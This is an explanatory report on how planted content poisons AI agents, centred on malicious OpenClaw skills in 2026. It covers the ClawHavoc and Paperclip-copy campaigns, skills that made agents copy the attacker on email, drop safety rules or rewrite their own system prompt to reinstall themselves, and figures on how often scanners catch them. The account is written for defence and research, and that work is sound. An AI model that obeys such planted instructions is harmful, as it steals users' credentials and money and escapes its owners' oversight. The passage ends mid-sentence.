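# Data poisoning of shared AI agent ecosystems: how planted content steers agents, and what defends against it

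## How AI agents take in content that strangers can write

Data poisoning of AI agents means placing false or malicious content where agents will read it, to change what they later say or do. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can open web pages, read mail, edit files and run commands as well as answer questions. Much of what an agent reads while working comes from people its user has never met. In early 2026, always-on personal agents came into wide use, most of them modelled on the open-source framework OpenClaw. Public sites for these agents soon followed, including ClawHub, which offers add-on abilities for download, and Moltbook, a social network whose members are mostly agents. Attackers soon ran campaigns of malicious uploads to ClawHub. Poisoning training data is a separate attack because it corrupts the model itself while its makers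 are building it, whereas content that an agent reads while working changes only the model's input.

### What goes into an agent's context

A language model receives the contents of a mailbox or website as text. Its context is all the text it has at a given moment, and it continues that text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To use a tool, the model writes a request, for example to fetch a page. The program around the model carries out the request and appends the result to the context. The model then continues from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) describes the same cycle for browsing. At each step the agent receives an observation of the page, including anything a stranger has written there, and returns an action such as a click. The changed page becomes the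 next observation.

An agent's context already holds a good deal of text before the user types anything. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw and similar agents open a session. The program loads a set of files into the system prompt, the standing text that comes before every conversation. These files contain rules of behaviour, a persona, facts about the owner, tool settings, long-term notes and a list of background tasks. Messages and tool results are added after the system prompt. When the text nears the model's limit, the program compresses the older turns into a summary, so a web page from earlier in the day may remain as a sentence or two next to a summary of what the user said.

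The most privileged way for a stranger's text to reach an agent is through a skill, a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs to give the agent a new ability. According to *Skills*, a page of the OpenClaw framework's documentation, each skill is a folder containing a text file with a name, a description and instructions. When a run starts, OpenClaw puts the names, descriptions and locations of the available skills into the system prompt. This adds about 24 tokens per skill, plus the length of those fields. If a task seems to match a skill, the agent opens the full file and follows it. People publish and download skills through public registries such as OpenClaw's ClawHub, where installing a skill takes a single command. An unknown publisher's words can therefore be in the system prompt, alongside the owner's rules, before the user has asked for anything.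 A harmful skill is also hard to recognize by its form, because the body of a skill is a set of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow.

Web pages, emails and posts give a stranger less influence over an agent, because the agent reads them for information and the stranger usually controls only a small part of the page. *It's a TRAP!* ran its tests on copies of six services (Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork), chosen because users can write in so many of their fields, such as reviews, comments, posts and biographies. In one scenario, an attacker plants text in the location field of a calendar event without having to break into the calendar, and the agent reads it when the user asks for the event's details.

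What an agent reads can also outlast the session through persistent memory, which consists of notes that the agent saves and reads again later. In OpenClaw, these notes are plain text files. A long-term file loads at the start of a session, and the daily notes for today and yesterday load when the user resets the conversation. According to the documentation, the model remembers only what has been written to disk. The user need not be the one who writes these notes. Zhang and colleagues describe a step, present in some configurations, in which a language model decides which parts of the session to save permanently just before the session is compressed. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds other sources of notes, including automatic summaries of dialogue, observations of the agent's surroundings and notes passed on by other agents. Some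 systems also keep a shared memory that several users or agents write to and read from, so one person's note becomes background knowledge for another.

The last component is the heartbeat, a timer that wakes an agent at intervals to check its sources without a request from the user. By default, OpenClaw fires it every 30 minutes, or every hour with some login methods. The program sends the agent a standard prompt as a user message, and the agent goes through its checklist of inboxes, calendars and feeds. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a fixed acknowledgement, which the program discards, so the user sees nothing. Heartbeats run in the main session, where the user also chats with the agent. A setting gives each heartbeat a fresh session, but it is off by default, and the documentation recommends it mainly to save money on tokens. At one heartbeat every 30 minutes, an agent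 wakes 48 times a day, and whatever it reads can still be in its context when the user next asks a question.

### Instructions and information in one stream

Software engineers have dealt with the confusion of commands and data before. In SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old, someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the input is never interpreted as a command, whatever it contains. In December 2025, David C explained for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, why language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token from a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in that process separates the owner's rules from the text of a web page. Developers can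 label outside material and train a model to give some passages more weight than others, but according to David C, these methods try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent treats them as orders. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so even though the candidate never had access to the system. If the model can also use tools, the attack can cause any damage those tools allow. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which an outsider gets a privileged program to use its powers for them.

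This argument is based on how the models work. It implies that planted instructions have some chance of succeeding, not that they usually do. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, cites a benchmark in which simple handwritten injections diverted web agents at least partly in up to 86% of scenarios, though the attackers reached their full goal much less often. In another set of tests in the paper, on banking-style tasks, the average success rate was around 20%. Both results date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of the rates for current models. Better training can lower these rates, but David C argues that it may never guarantee a rate of zero by design, as parameterised queries did for databases. The NCSC therefore advises relying mainly on ordinary code that limits what the agent can do.

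Prompt injection is older than AI agents. Security writers coined the term in 2022, when the assumed attacker was the user typing the prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content the model reads. The paper showed that text on a web page, invisible to human visitors, could steer the version of Bing Chat that ran in a browser sidebar. It also demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools and on test applications built on GPT-4. Its evidence about products is now dated, but its forecasts have held up rather well. When memory was still an optional extra for ChatGPT plugins, the paper described an injection that survives between sessions by getting itself copied into memory, and one application writing an injection into a memory that other applications share.

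### Who the attacker is, and what they plant

The attacker considered here is someone who can publish on an open platform, for example by uploading a skill, writing a post, editing a page or sending an email. They cannot access the victim's machine, the system prompt or the memory files, and they can see only what the victim's agent does in public. Zhang and colleagues use this threat model in their forum experiment. They also let the attacker run several accounts and hold a moderator's role, since neither requires breaking into a system.

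The limits apply at the start of an attack but may not last. A skill can include scripts, and once the user has installed it and the agent runs them, the publisher's code has the same permissions as the agent. The limits are also less clear for shared memory, where the stranger may be a fellow user who is allowed to write to the store.

A published success rate may not apply to attackers with less access than the study assumed. Lin and colleagues cite AgentPoison, an attack that succeeded more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the entries poisoned. That attacker could write directly to the collection of records from which the agent retrieves. Someone who can only post on a forum also needs the agent to find the post and then keep it, so the 80% rate does not carry over.

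An attacker can plant an instruction or a falsehood. An instruction tells the agent to do something, such as send a file to an outside address. A falsehood makes a claim that the agent may then act on, such as that a certain version of a software library is safe. Zhang and colleagues argue that falsehoods are less likely to look suspicious to the model or trigger its safety training, because they resemble the ordinary information the agent went to fetch. A filter that searches for commands will miss them. Language models lack a structural separation between data and instructions, but even a perfect one would not stop falsehoods, because the model would still use them as data.

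False claims also have drawbacks for an attacker. A false claim about a library has no effect until the user wants that library, and it can bias a recommendation but cannot easily make an agent empty a mailbox. It can also be refuted if the truth is on record and the agent looks it up.

### From exposure to behaviour

Zhang and colleagues open with a scenario in which a user's agent checks email in the background. One message, apparently from a colleague, recommends a particular version of a program for an upcoming deployment. The user never opens the message, but the agent reads it and records the recommendation in its notes. Several days later, the user asks the agent to deploy the program, and the agent picks that version. This is what a user would want if the colleague is real and the advice is sound, but the agent would take the same steps if the sender were an impostor and the version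 had a known security hole.

The scenario has three stages, and it helps to keep them apart:

- **Exposure:** the agent reads the planted content.
- **Storage:** the content ends up in a saved note.
- **Behaviour:** it changes a later answer or action.

Zhang and colleagues call the middle stage "memory" and include both the open session and saved notes in it, since a claim can affect the next answer even if no one saves it. Lin and colleagues divide the sequence into more phases, treating writing, maintaining and retrieving a note as separate phases and adding two more, in which notes spread between agents and are removed.

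For an attack that depends on saved notes, the chance of success from start to finish is a product:

P(success) = P(exposure) × P(storage, given exposure) × P(behaviour, given storage)

The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the agent did what the planted content was meant to cause, and it depends on where the test starts. In a hypothetical case, an agent comes across a planted post in 80% of runs, saves it as a note in half of those, and acts on the note in half of the runs where it saved one. The attack succeeds in 20% of runs, but an experiment that began with the note already in place would measure 50%. Lin and colleagues raise this point about one study of dormant instructions in memory. The study's main protocol tested the writing of instructions to memory separately from their later use, so its activation rate is not the success rate of a whole attack.

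Storing a claim tends to strip its provenance, the record of where it came from and who wrote or changed it. A note may keep the recommended version number but omit that it came from an unverified email. Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering" because the agent later presents the claim as its own knowledge, so a user who would have doubted a forum post has no cue to doubt it. Storage can also make a claim sound more certain. In an experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, the saved notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had, and editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less. The delay between reading the email and choosing a version also makes detection harder, since a check that inspects one exchange at a time can cover either step but never both together.

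### The six categories of "AI Agent Traps"

Franklin and colleagues give the broadest classification of such attacks. They define a trap as content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. They group traps by the part of the agent or its surroundings that each one targets.

| Category | Target | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands sit in parts of a page or file that software parses and people do not see |
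| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted or authoritative-sounding wording biases a conclusion without giving any command |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False or dormant entries enter knowledge bases, saved notes or the examples an agent learns from |
| Behavioural control | Action | Explicit commands lead the agent to drop its safeguards, leak data or start sub-agents that serve the attacker |
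| Systemic | Groups of agents | Shared signals or fake identities set off failures across many agents at once |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | The agent's output plays on the habits of the person who is supposed to check it |

Real cases rarely fit just one category, as Franklin and colleagues acknowledge. A malicious skill belongs mainly under behavioural control. Hidden instructions on a website or in a project file are delivered through content injection, but usually result in behavioural control. The misleading email about a software version starts as semantic manipulation and becomes a cognitive state trap once the agent saves it. Poisoning a shared memory is also a cognitive state trap. Posts on a network like Moltbook can fit almost any category, depending on whether they give orders or make claims. If one person runs many accounts there to fake agreement, that is a Sybil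 attack, which Franklin and colleagues class as a systemic trap.

There is less evidence for the bottom two rows, which the paper describes as more theoretical and predicts will matter once agents interact at scale. For the human overseer, the paper cites an incident report in which AI summarising tools picked up invisible text and passed ransomware commands on to users as steps for fixing a problem.

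## Malicious skills on ClawHub and other registries in 2026

Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, in November 2025. By early February 2026 it had more than 160,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The antivirus company Bitdefender put the number of third-party skills at about 5,000 at that point in its *Technical Advisory* on the attacks on OpenClaw's users. Most of the skills came from ClawHub.

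At launch, ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old publish a skill, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus firm Antiy. Nobody had to approve the upload. OpenSourceMalware, whose researchers hunt for malicious packages in several registries, found no evidence that any security tool scanned the skills. Many of the malicious skills they found had the harmful part in plain text in the first paragraph of the instructions, so even a crude check might have caught them.

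A skill on OpenClaw can do a great deal of damage because its instructions and scripts have the same permissions as the agent. A phone, by contrast, asks its owner whether a new app may use the camera or read the contacts. Agents are also logged in to their owners' accounts, and Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill can act through those sessions. A message sent this way looks to the mail provider like any other message from the owner. Bitdefender adds that many users give the agent access to the whole disk and the command line for convenience.

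### The ClawHavoc campaign

Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. It posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. A few more followed before 31 January, when seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills. One account, hightower6eu, uploaded 354 of them.

The security firm Koi (2026) disclosed the attack on 1 February, after checking all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judging 341 of them malicious. Of these, 335 used nearly the same method and appeared to come from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit (The Hacker News, 2026), and Koi wrote up the results in the agent's voice. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding.

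The attackers imitated tools that people were likely to look for. Koi counted 111 skills for cryptocurrency wallets and related tools, 57 for YouTube, 34 for Polymarket and 17 for Google's office programs. Another 29 had names that a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own command-line tool. Many were copies of one another with a few random characters added to the name.

Most of these skills worked the same way. A user who wanted to summarise YouTube videos, for example, found a skill with long, professional-looking documentation. One section listed another program as a requirement, and that program was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, chat logs and the keys people use to log in to servers, and it looks for more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. On Windows, Koi found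 a program that records keystrokes.

None of this required a flaw in OpenClaw or in a language model. Antiy thinks the attackers probably had an AI write the 500 to 700 lines of documentation. It also offers a plausible explanation for why technically skilled people fell for the trick. Many OpenClaw users are engineers who would be wary of a program attached to an email, but they are used to installing extra components to get an AI tool running, so one more does not seem odd.

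Of the other six malicious skills in Koi's audit, three asked for a fake authentication tool. Two searched Polymarket as promised, but the search function also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The last one posed as a weather tool and sent out the file in which OpenClaw keeps its passwords for paid AI services.

### Tricking the user and steering the agent

The published accounts differ on who installed the malware. Koi describes instructions that a human reads and follows. In the account from Snyk (2026), another security firm, the agent downloads a skill, reads that a component is missing, and passes the request on to its user with a link. The user then runs the installer. Bitdefender's advisory likewise classes ClawHavoc as "user-triggered". Unit 42, however, describes the same kind of false prerequisite as an instruction to the agent, which would then fetch and run the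 malware itself. Bitdefender's consumer article, *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?*, also differs from its advisory, describing hidden commands that run in the background once the skill is installed.

These accounts can all be right, because the user and the agent may read the same text. An agent with command-line access might follow the installation steps, while one with tighter settings or a more cautious model would ask first. But the February reports best document a trick aimed at people, and none gives the number of machines on which an agent ran the installer unprompted.

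The agent still matters in that version, because a request to install something is more convincing from the user's own assistant than from a stranger's web page. This attack is what Franklin and colleagues call a human-in-the-loop trap, a category for which they had little real-world evidence.

With the two Polymarket skills that contained the hidden remote control, by contrast, the agent itself started the malicious code, without any human mistake after the installation. When a user asked about betting markets, the agent ran the skill's script to look them up, and the script did its harm during the lookup. Nothing had deceived the language model or changed its goals. It called a tool that the user had installed for that purpose. This is a Trojan horse that the agent runs instead of the user, so a model that is good at resisting planted instructions would be no safer unless it also read the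 code first.

A skill steers an agent in the full sense when its text changes what the agent decides to do or recommend. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, announced on 2 February that its language-model analysis of OpenClaw skills would look for instructions that could push an agent into unsafe behaviour. The clearest cases of such steering became public months later.

### Why the published totals differ

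News reports have put the number of malicious skills on ClawHub at anywhere from 341 to 1,184, and their share at 12% to 20%. Most of the differences are due to when the figures were collected and which skills they cover. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, also counted malicious skills on several marketplaces for Snyk. Cisco gave another widely repeated figure when it announced DefenseClaw, a free security tool for OpenClaw.

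| Source | Date in 2026 | Skills covered | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, update | 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | Just under 8% |
| Bitdefender, consumer article | First week of February | Number not disclosed | Not given | About 17% |
| Bitdefender, advisory | Early February | Packages on ClawHub | Almost 900 | Nearly 20% |
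| Antiy | 5 February | ClawHub's whole upload history | 1,184 | Not given |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 5 February | 3,984 on major marketplaces | 76 | 1.9% |
| Cisco | March | No count of its own | Over 800 | Roughly 20% |

Koi's two figures show how much the date matters. In the roughly two weeks between them, ClawHub grew to almost four times its size. The number of malicious skills Koi had found more than doubled, but their share of the registry fell. The 8% is approximate because the 824 seems to be a running total that may include skills ClawHub had already taken down.

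Antiy's total is the highest because it includes skills that were no longer available. ClawHub listed 3,498 skills at the time of Antiy's report, after a large clean-up, so dividing 1,184 by that number (34%) would not give the share of listed skills that were malicious. Antiy also credits hightower6eu with 677 packages and the next most active account with 390, nearly double Bitdefender's counts of 354 and 199. Antiy may have counted successive versions of a skill separately, though it does not explain its method, or the accounts may have uploaded more between the two counts.

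Those two accounts are responsible for 90% of Antiy's total, so the number of skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Antiy found 12 accounts and Bitdefender 14. Some of the accounts may not have belonged to the attackers. One dated from 2016 and had published both clean and malicious skills, which Bitdefender takes as a sign that it was hijacked. A minimum account age of one week doesn't block older accounts that have been hijacked.

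Bitdefender did not disclose how many skills it had analysed (Watson, 2026, *Bitdefender warns OpenClaw AI skills rife with malware*), so its 17% cannot be converted into a number of skills. The advisory gives counts of almost 900 malicious skills in a registry of about 5,000. That is 18%, which is close to both of the company's percentages, so the figures probably describe much the same situation a few days apart.

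Cisco's announcement attributes over 800 skills, roughly 20% of the registry, to ClawHavoc alone. It doesn't describe a count, and its figure is almost certainly not independent confirmation. Koi's update gives a similar number of skills, but there they made up 8% of the registry. Bitdefender's advisory fits both the number and the percentage, but it attributes only about 300 of its skills to ClawHavoc and assigns others to separate campaigns.

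The Snyk count by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is far lower than the rest, mainly, it seems, because they used a stricter definition of malicious. They confirmed 76 malicious payloads. They also found that 13.4% of the skills had at least one critical security problem, but such problems can result from carelessness. Quoting 13.4% as the share of malicious skills would overstate their result sevenfold. Their sample also included marketplaces other than ClawHub, and ClawHavoc may have been less active on those marketplaces.

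Very likely, several hundred of the skills on ClawHub in the first days of February were malicious, between a tenth and a fifth of the total, and a few accounts had uploaded most of them. These shares describe one registry during an attack, so a later census of 98,380 skills is a better guide to how common malicious skills are in general.

### Removals and screening at ClawHub

ClawHub first removed malicious skills by hand and asked users for help. Steinberger added a report button, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three different users had reported. Antiy thought these measures were necessary but far from sufficient, and compared them with the automated analysis, spot checks and review staff that phone app stores have built up over years of similar attacks.

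Manual removal was slow, and the attackers could easily start again. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes one skill that used the registry's name and had 7,743 downloads. A Snyk researcher identified it on 2 February, and ClawHub removed it the next day. Later that day, another Snyk researcher found a new variant on the site. On 5 February, Antiy found that 60 malicious skills from a single account were still accessible, with 14,285 downloads in total.

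ClawHub began screening skills automatically on 7 February, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. OpenClaw's announcement says that ClawHub packs the files of each new skill into a single bundle and computes its fingerprint. If VirusTotal has already analysed an identical bundle, ClawHub uses the existing result. Otherwise it uploads the bundle, and a language model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they do. ClawHub approves a skill that gets a benign verdict, attaches a warning to a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one. It also rescans every active skill daily in case a clean one has changed.

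OpenClaw warned that a skill that uses ordinary language to direct an agent towards something harmful will not match any virus signature, and that a clean scan does not make a skill safe. The screening suited the February attacks well, since most of them led to known malware, but it is much less suited to skills that steer the agent.

ClawHub later added a review system, ClawScan, which combines the results of several scanners into one verdict, and announced on 1 June that NVIDIA would help with the screening. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, presents a snapshot of the registry from 31 May. Of 67,453 skills, ClawScan had labelled 206 (0.3%) malicious and 25,504 suspicious. Part of the drop from February's shares is real, because ClawHub had deleted the big campaigns and had grown enormously. But the labels come from an automated system, and a malicious skill that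 evades it appears in the snapshot as clean. Koc and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenClaw's foundation or NVIDIA, say they are not estimating how many malicious skills there are.

### What Unit 42 still found by May

Unit 42 searched for skills of that kind between February and May 2026. Fadilpašić (2026) reported the results on 25 June in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*. The team described five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts involved.

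Two of the five skills closely resembled ClawHavoc. They appeared on 17 May, posed as assistants for users of the charting site TradingView, and used the false prerequisite that Koi had described three and a half months earlier. Only the malware and the server it came from were new. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of them and given no verdict on the other. This is Unit 42's most damaging finding for the registry, because the method was obvious and more than 300 examples of it had already been published. A third skill delivered Atomic Stealer from the same server as the February campaigns. The security firm JFrog had exposed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

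The remaining two skills contained no malware in the usual sense. One offered to compare banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question about money, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from a server outside the registry and recommend them through referral links that could earn the skill's publisher a commission. The publisher could also change the list, and therefore the advice, at any time without releasing a new version of the skill.

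Many honest comparison sites also earn commissions, but this case is worse because users would take the recommendation for their own agent's judgement, and because the list came from a domain linked to earlier malicious campaigns. The agent only answers the question and includes a link, so even a user who has learned never to install unknown programs would see no sign of an attack.

The other skill drew agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. Agents that had installed it paid money into the skill operator's wallet. When enough of them had joined, the operator bought a new token at its lowest price, before any of the agents received a share, and then put the token on public sale. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real interest and bid the price up, and the operator could then sell. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme. Except for the use of agents as the crowd,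 it is an old kind of fraud, in which promoters inflate the price of something they own and then sell it to latecomers.

Both skills are good evidence that people try to make money by steering agents, but poor evidence of how well it works. Unit 42 reports several confirmed token launches but does not say how many agents took part or how much money was involved. It is also unclear how many owners knew what they were joining, since someone might knowingly install a token-trading skill without realising that the operator buys first. The five skills are also only the ones Unit 42 chose to describe, from a registry of tens of thousands.

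### Skills that turned malicious after publication

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for agents, reported a more patient attack in August 2026. It took place on skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. Its report, *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, reconstructs the attack almost day by day.

On 2 July the attacker registered a web address and a GitHub organisation with names closely resembling those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied all of Paperclip's public code, including its set of skills. By 5 July the copied skills, still identical to the originals, were on skills.sh, and one already showed 2,264 installs. On 11 July the attacker changed the skills, adding a setup document for agents that listed downloading and running a program as part of installing Paperclip. The program searched the computer for passwords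 and access keys and sent them to the attacker. That day the skills ranked eighth on the registry's list of trending skills.

Security engineers call this weakness "time of check to time of use", meaning that something changes after someone inspects it but before anyone uses it. A reviewer who read the skills on 5 July would have been right to approve them. ClawHub's daily scans are meant to catch such later changes, and pinning each skill to the version they first checked would also have protected users who installed it early.

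The same attacker had much less success on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Outside researchers spotted a malicious package there in under two hours on 13 July and another within an hour on 20 July. The skills stayed up until 2 August, 22 days after they had turned malicious. The comparison is somewhat unfair to skills.sh, because the PyPI packages contained the malware itself, while the skills contained only directions for getting it. But PyPI also has years of experience with such attacks, and people who watch new uploads as they arrive. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Copies may survive in other projects and on users' machines.

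This case is better evidence of steering than anything from February. The instructions in the setup document were addressed to the agent, and Zenity tested the skills by letting a live agent use them in a sealed environment, where it watched the attacker's server deliver the program and the program collect credentials. Zenity (2026) announced the wider research on 6 August and reported dozens of other malicious skills in public registries. More than 30% of the skills it classed as dangerous got OpenClaw or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to download files and run them. One included instructions for the agent to edit its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Zenity launched its own skill-testing service in the same announcement, so it had a commercial reason to stress what other scanners miss. Zenity gives no attack success rate.

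### Installs, victims and losses

The most widely repeated figure from Zenity's report was 1.7 million installs, the sum of the counters that skills.sh displayed for the fake Paperclip skills. Zenity warns that this is not a number of people. The skills were in the same repository and referred to one another, so one user could easily add to several counters. Zenity saw six of them on the trending list in July, and the individual counters later stood at nearly 300,000 each. If most users installed the whole set, the 1.7 million would represent about 300,000 installations of the set. The number of people could be lower still, because someone who installed the set on three machines would count three times.

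Some of the installs, though probably not most, also date from before 11 July, when the skills were still harmless. The counters ran for six days before the change and three weeks after it. Installing a skill also only exposed an agent to the attack. For the theft to happen through the setup document, the agent had to open the document, usually because it was trying to install Paperclip, and follow its instructions. Zenity advises companies to treat a computer as compromised if the malicious program ran on it, and otherwise to investigate the installation. The 1.7 million figure therefore shows that the skills were prominent for weeks and that many agents could have read them, but it is very weak evidence of how many credentials the attacker got. Zenity does not know the number of victims.

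The security firm AIR published a fake skill as a test and said in June 2026 that the skill had passed every scanner and reached 26,000 agents. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* includes the 26,000 figure, which comes from AIR itself.

No confirmed victims of malicious skills, or losses from them, seem to be public. Koi, Antiy, Bitdefender, Unit 42 and Zenity name no person or company that lost money or passwords to one, and none of them estimates the total damage. Bitdefender found OpenClaw hundreds of times in its business customers' networks, but this shows only that employees had installed the agent.

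The lack of reported losses is not very reassuring. These firms mostly studied the registries and the attackers' servers, where they would not see whether a victim's wallet had been drained. Someone whose passwords are stolen may notice only weeks later and have no reason to suspect a skill that summarised videos. There are also some signs that the attacks made money. The server behind the February attacks was still delivering malware more than three months after Koi exposed it, and new skills were still sending victims there.

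## How common malicious skills are and how well scanners find them

Most early counts of malicious skills come from ClawHub while it was under attack. In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a much wider sample for *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collecting 98,380 skills from two other registries. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%, which is about a hundredth of the highest rates on ClawHub. When malicious skills are this rare, most alarms from even a fairly accurate scanner are false.

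### The census of 98,380 skills

The two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, list skills from public GitHub repositories without vetting them. The skills are mainly for coding agents such as Claude Code. Liu and colleagues took 25,187 skills from skills.rest and 73,193 from skillsmp.com, then narrowed the collection in three steps.

The researchers first searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords, sends data to an outside address or downloads and runs another program. Fixed search rules were enough for the scripts, but written instructions vary too much in phrasing, so the team also had a language model, GPT-5.2, check them for attempts to override the user, hide directions or push the agent into unsafe behaviour. This step flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.

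The other 94,093 skills matched none of the patterns, and Liu and colleagues treated them as probably benign. No later step can recover an attack missed at this stage. Their estimate of missed malicious skills covers only the flagged ones. If one in a thousand of the unflagged skills were malicious, that would add 94 malicious skills, more than half the number confirmed.

The team then ran all 4,287 candidates in a sandbox, a sealed environment that records which files a program opens, which other programs it starts and what it sends over the network. They planted fake passwords and keys there as bait. Each skill ran three to five times with different inputs and a 60-second limit, and 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the bait to an outside server. A sandbox only records what happens during the test, so it misses attacks that wait for a certain date, need a company's real server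 or spread their work over two sessions. Some malware also detects test environments and does nothing there.

Finally, two researchers independently read the code and logs of all 762 skills. They confirmed a skill only if both thought it was at least probably malicious, which left 157. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with good reasons for behaviour that looks alarming, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's security. This step depends on judgements about intent, but the two reviewers agreed in 94.5% of cases.

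The procedure errs toward missing attacks rather than accusing honest publishers, so the count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum. To estimate how many they had missed, the researchers reread 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. They judged 1.9% of the sample to be real attacks that needed more than one session. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 78 more malicious skills, which would raise the share to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that the sandbox had not set off. If all such candidates were malicious, the share would be about 4%.

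That is very unlikely. The paper's appendix calls these skills dormant malware, but nobody saw them do any harm. The figures are also inconsistent. Based on the sample, legitimate security tools were an estimated 4.9% of the unconfirmed candidates, but the legitimate tools among the 605 alone make up more than 7%. The true share of malicious skills was probably above 0.16% and well below 4%.

The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them. The paper treats the removals as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious. They offer some support, but a registry has little reason to defend a skill that researchers have reported as malware. The paper also reports a precision of 99.6% for its method, meaning that 99.6% of the skills it flagged in a test were malicious. The malicious skills in that test came from the same 157, so the figure cannot show that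 the original labels were right.

### Two strategies and one prolific actor

Liu and colleagues found two main strategies. In 110 of the 157 skills, the attacker had the agent or user download and run outside code, usually to steal passwords and access keys, without trying to override the agent's other instructions. In another 16, the attacker used written instructions to take control of the agent, without outside code. Eight skills used both strategies, and 23 used neither.

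One skill in the second group handled email and told the agent to copy the attacker on the user's messages without asking or telling the user. Another posed as a tool for making AI more truthful but overrode the agent's safety rules. A third connected the agent to Slack and forbade it to ask the user questions. These skills steer the agent without needing any malicious code.

The researchers found 84% of the problems they labelled in the skills' written instructions and only 8.5% in scripts. A scanner that reads only code would therefore miss most of the evidence. The written instructions can include directions to download a program, so the 84% figure doesn't mean that most of the attacks manipulated the agent.

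A single actor published 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%), so the census partly reflects one attacker's methods. Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, but all contained the same 26 lines, which assured users that their passwords were safe while the skill installed a program from an outside server. Without these skills, the malicious share falls to 0.07%. Credential theft also looks less dominant, since only about 25 skills of the first kind remain, against 16 of the second.

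### Why 0.16% and ClawHub's shares are compatible

The census and the ClawHub counts cover different registries at different times. Liu and colleagues collected the skills for their census in January and did not include ClawHub. The ClawHavoc campaign uploaded most of its skills to ClawHub on January 31.

The size of the registry matters even more. The 341 malicious skills that Koi found made up 12% of ClawHub when it was still small, but they would be only 0.35% of a collection of 98,380. A few busy accounts can therefore raise the malicious share of a small registry much more than that of a large one. The census also used a strict test, counting only skills that misbehaved within a minute of starting. ClawHub's lax rules explain less of the difference than one might expect, because skills.rest and skillsmp.com were no stricter.

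Later counts that cover several registries are mostly closer to the census. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) scanned about 134,000 skills from three registries, including ClawHub, and confirmed 131 (0.1%) as malicious. Its detector was set to raise few alarms, so this is also a minimum. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reported a much higher rate, with 206 of 6,309 skills (3.3%) judged malicious in July and August. But those verdicts came from a model, the sample left out skills that hardly anyone uses, and about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly offered as hacking tools.

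Outside a campaign, probably between 0.1% and 3% of skills in a large registry are malicious, and much of that range comes from different definitions of "malicious". Liu and colleagues checked again later in 2026 and found 12.6 times as many skills as in January, so the census figure is becoming outdated.

### Base rates and false alarms

A hypothetical scanner that catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones would be good by current standards. The table shows its results on 100,000 skills, first with the share of malicious skills found in the census and then with the 17% that Bitdefender reported for ClawHub in February.

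| | 0.16% malicious | 17% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 17,000 |
| Malicious skills caught | 144 | 15,300 |
| Benign skills | 99,840 | 83,000 |
| Benign skills flagged | 4,992 | 4,150 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 2.8% | 78.7% |

The general formula is:

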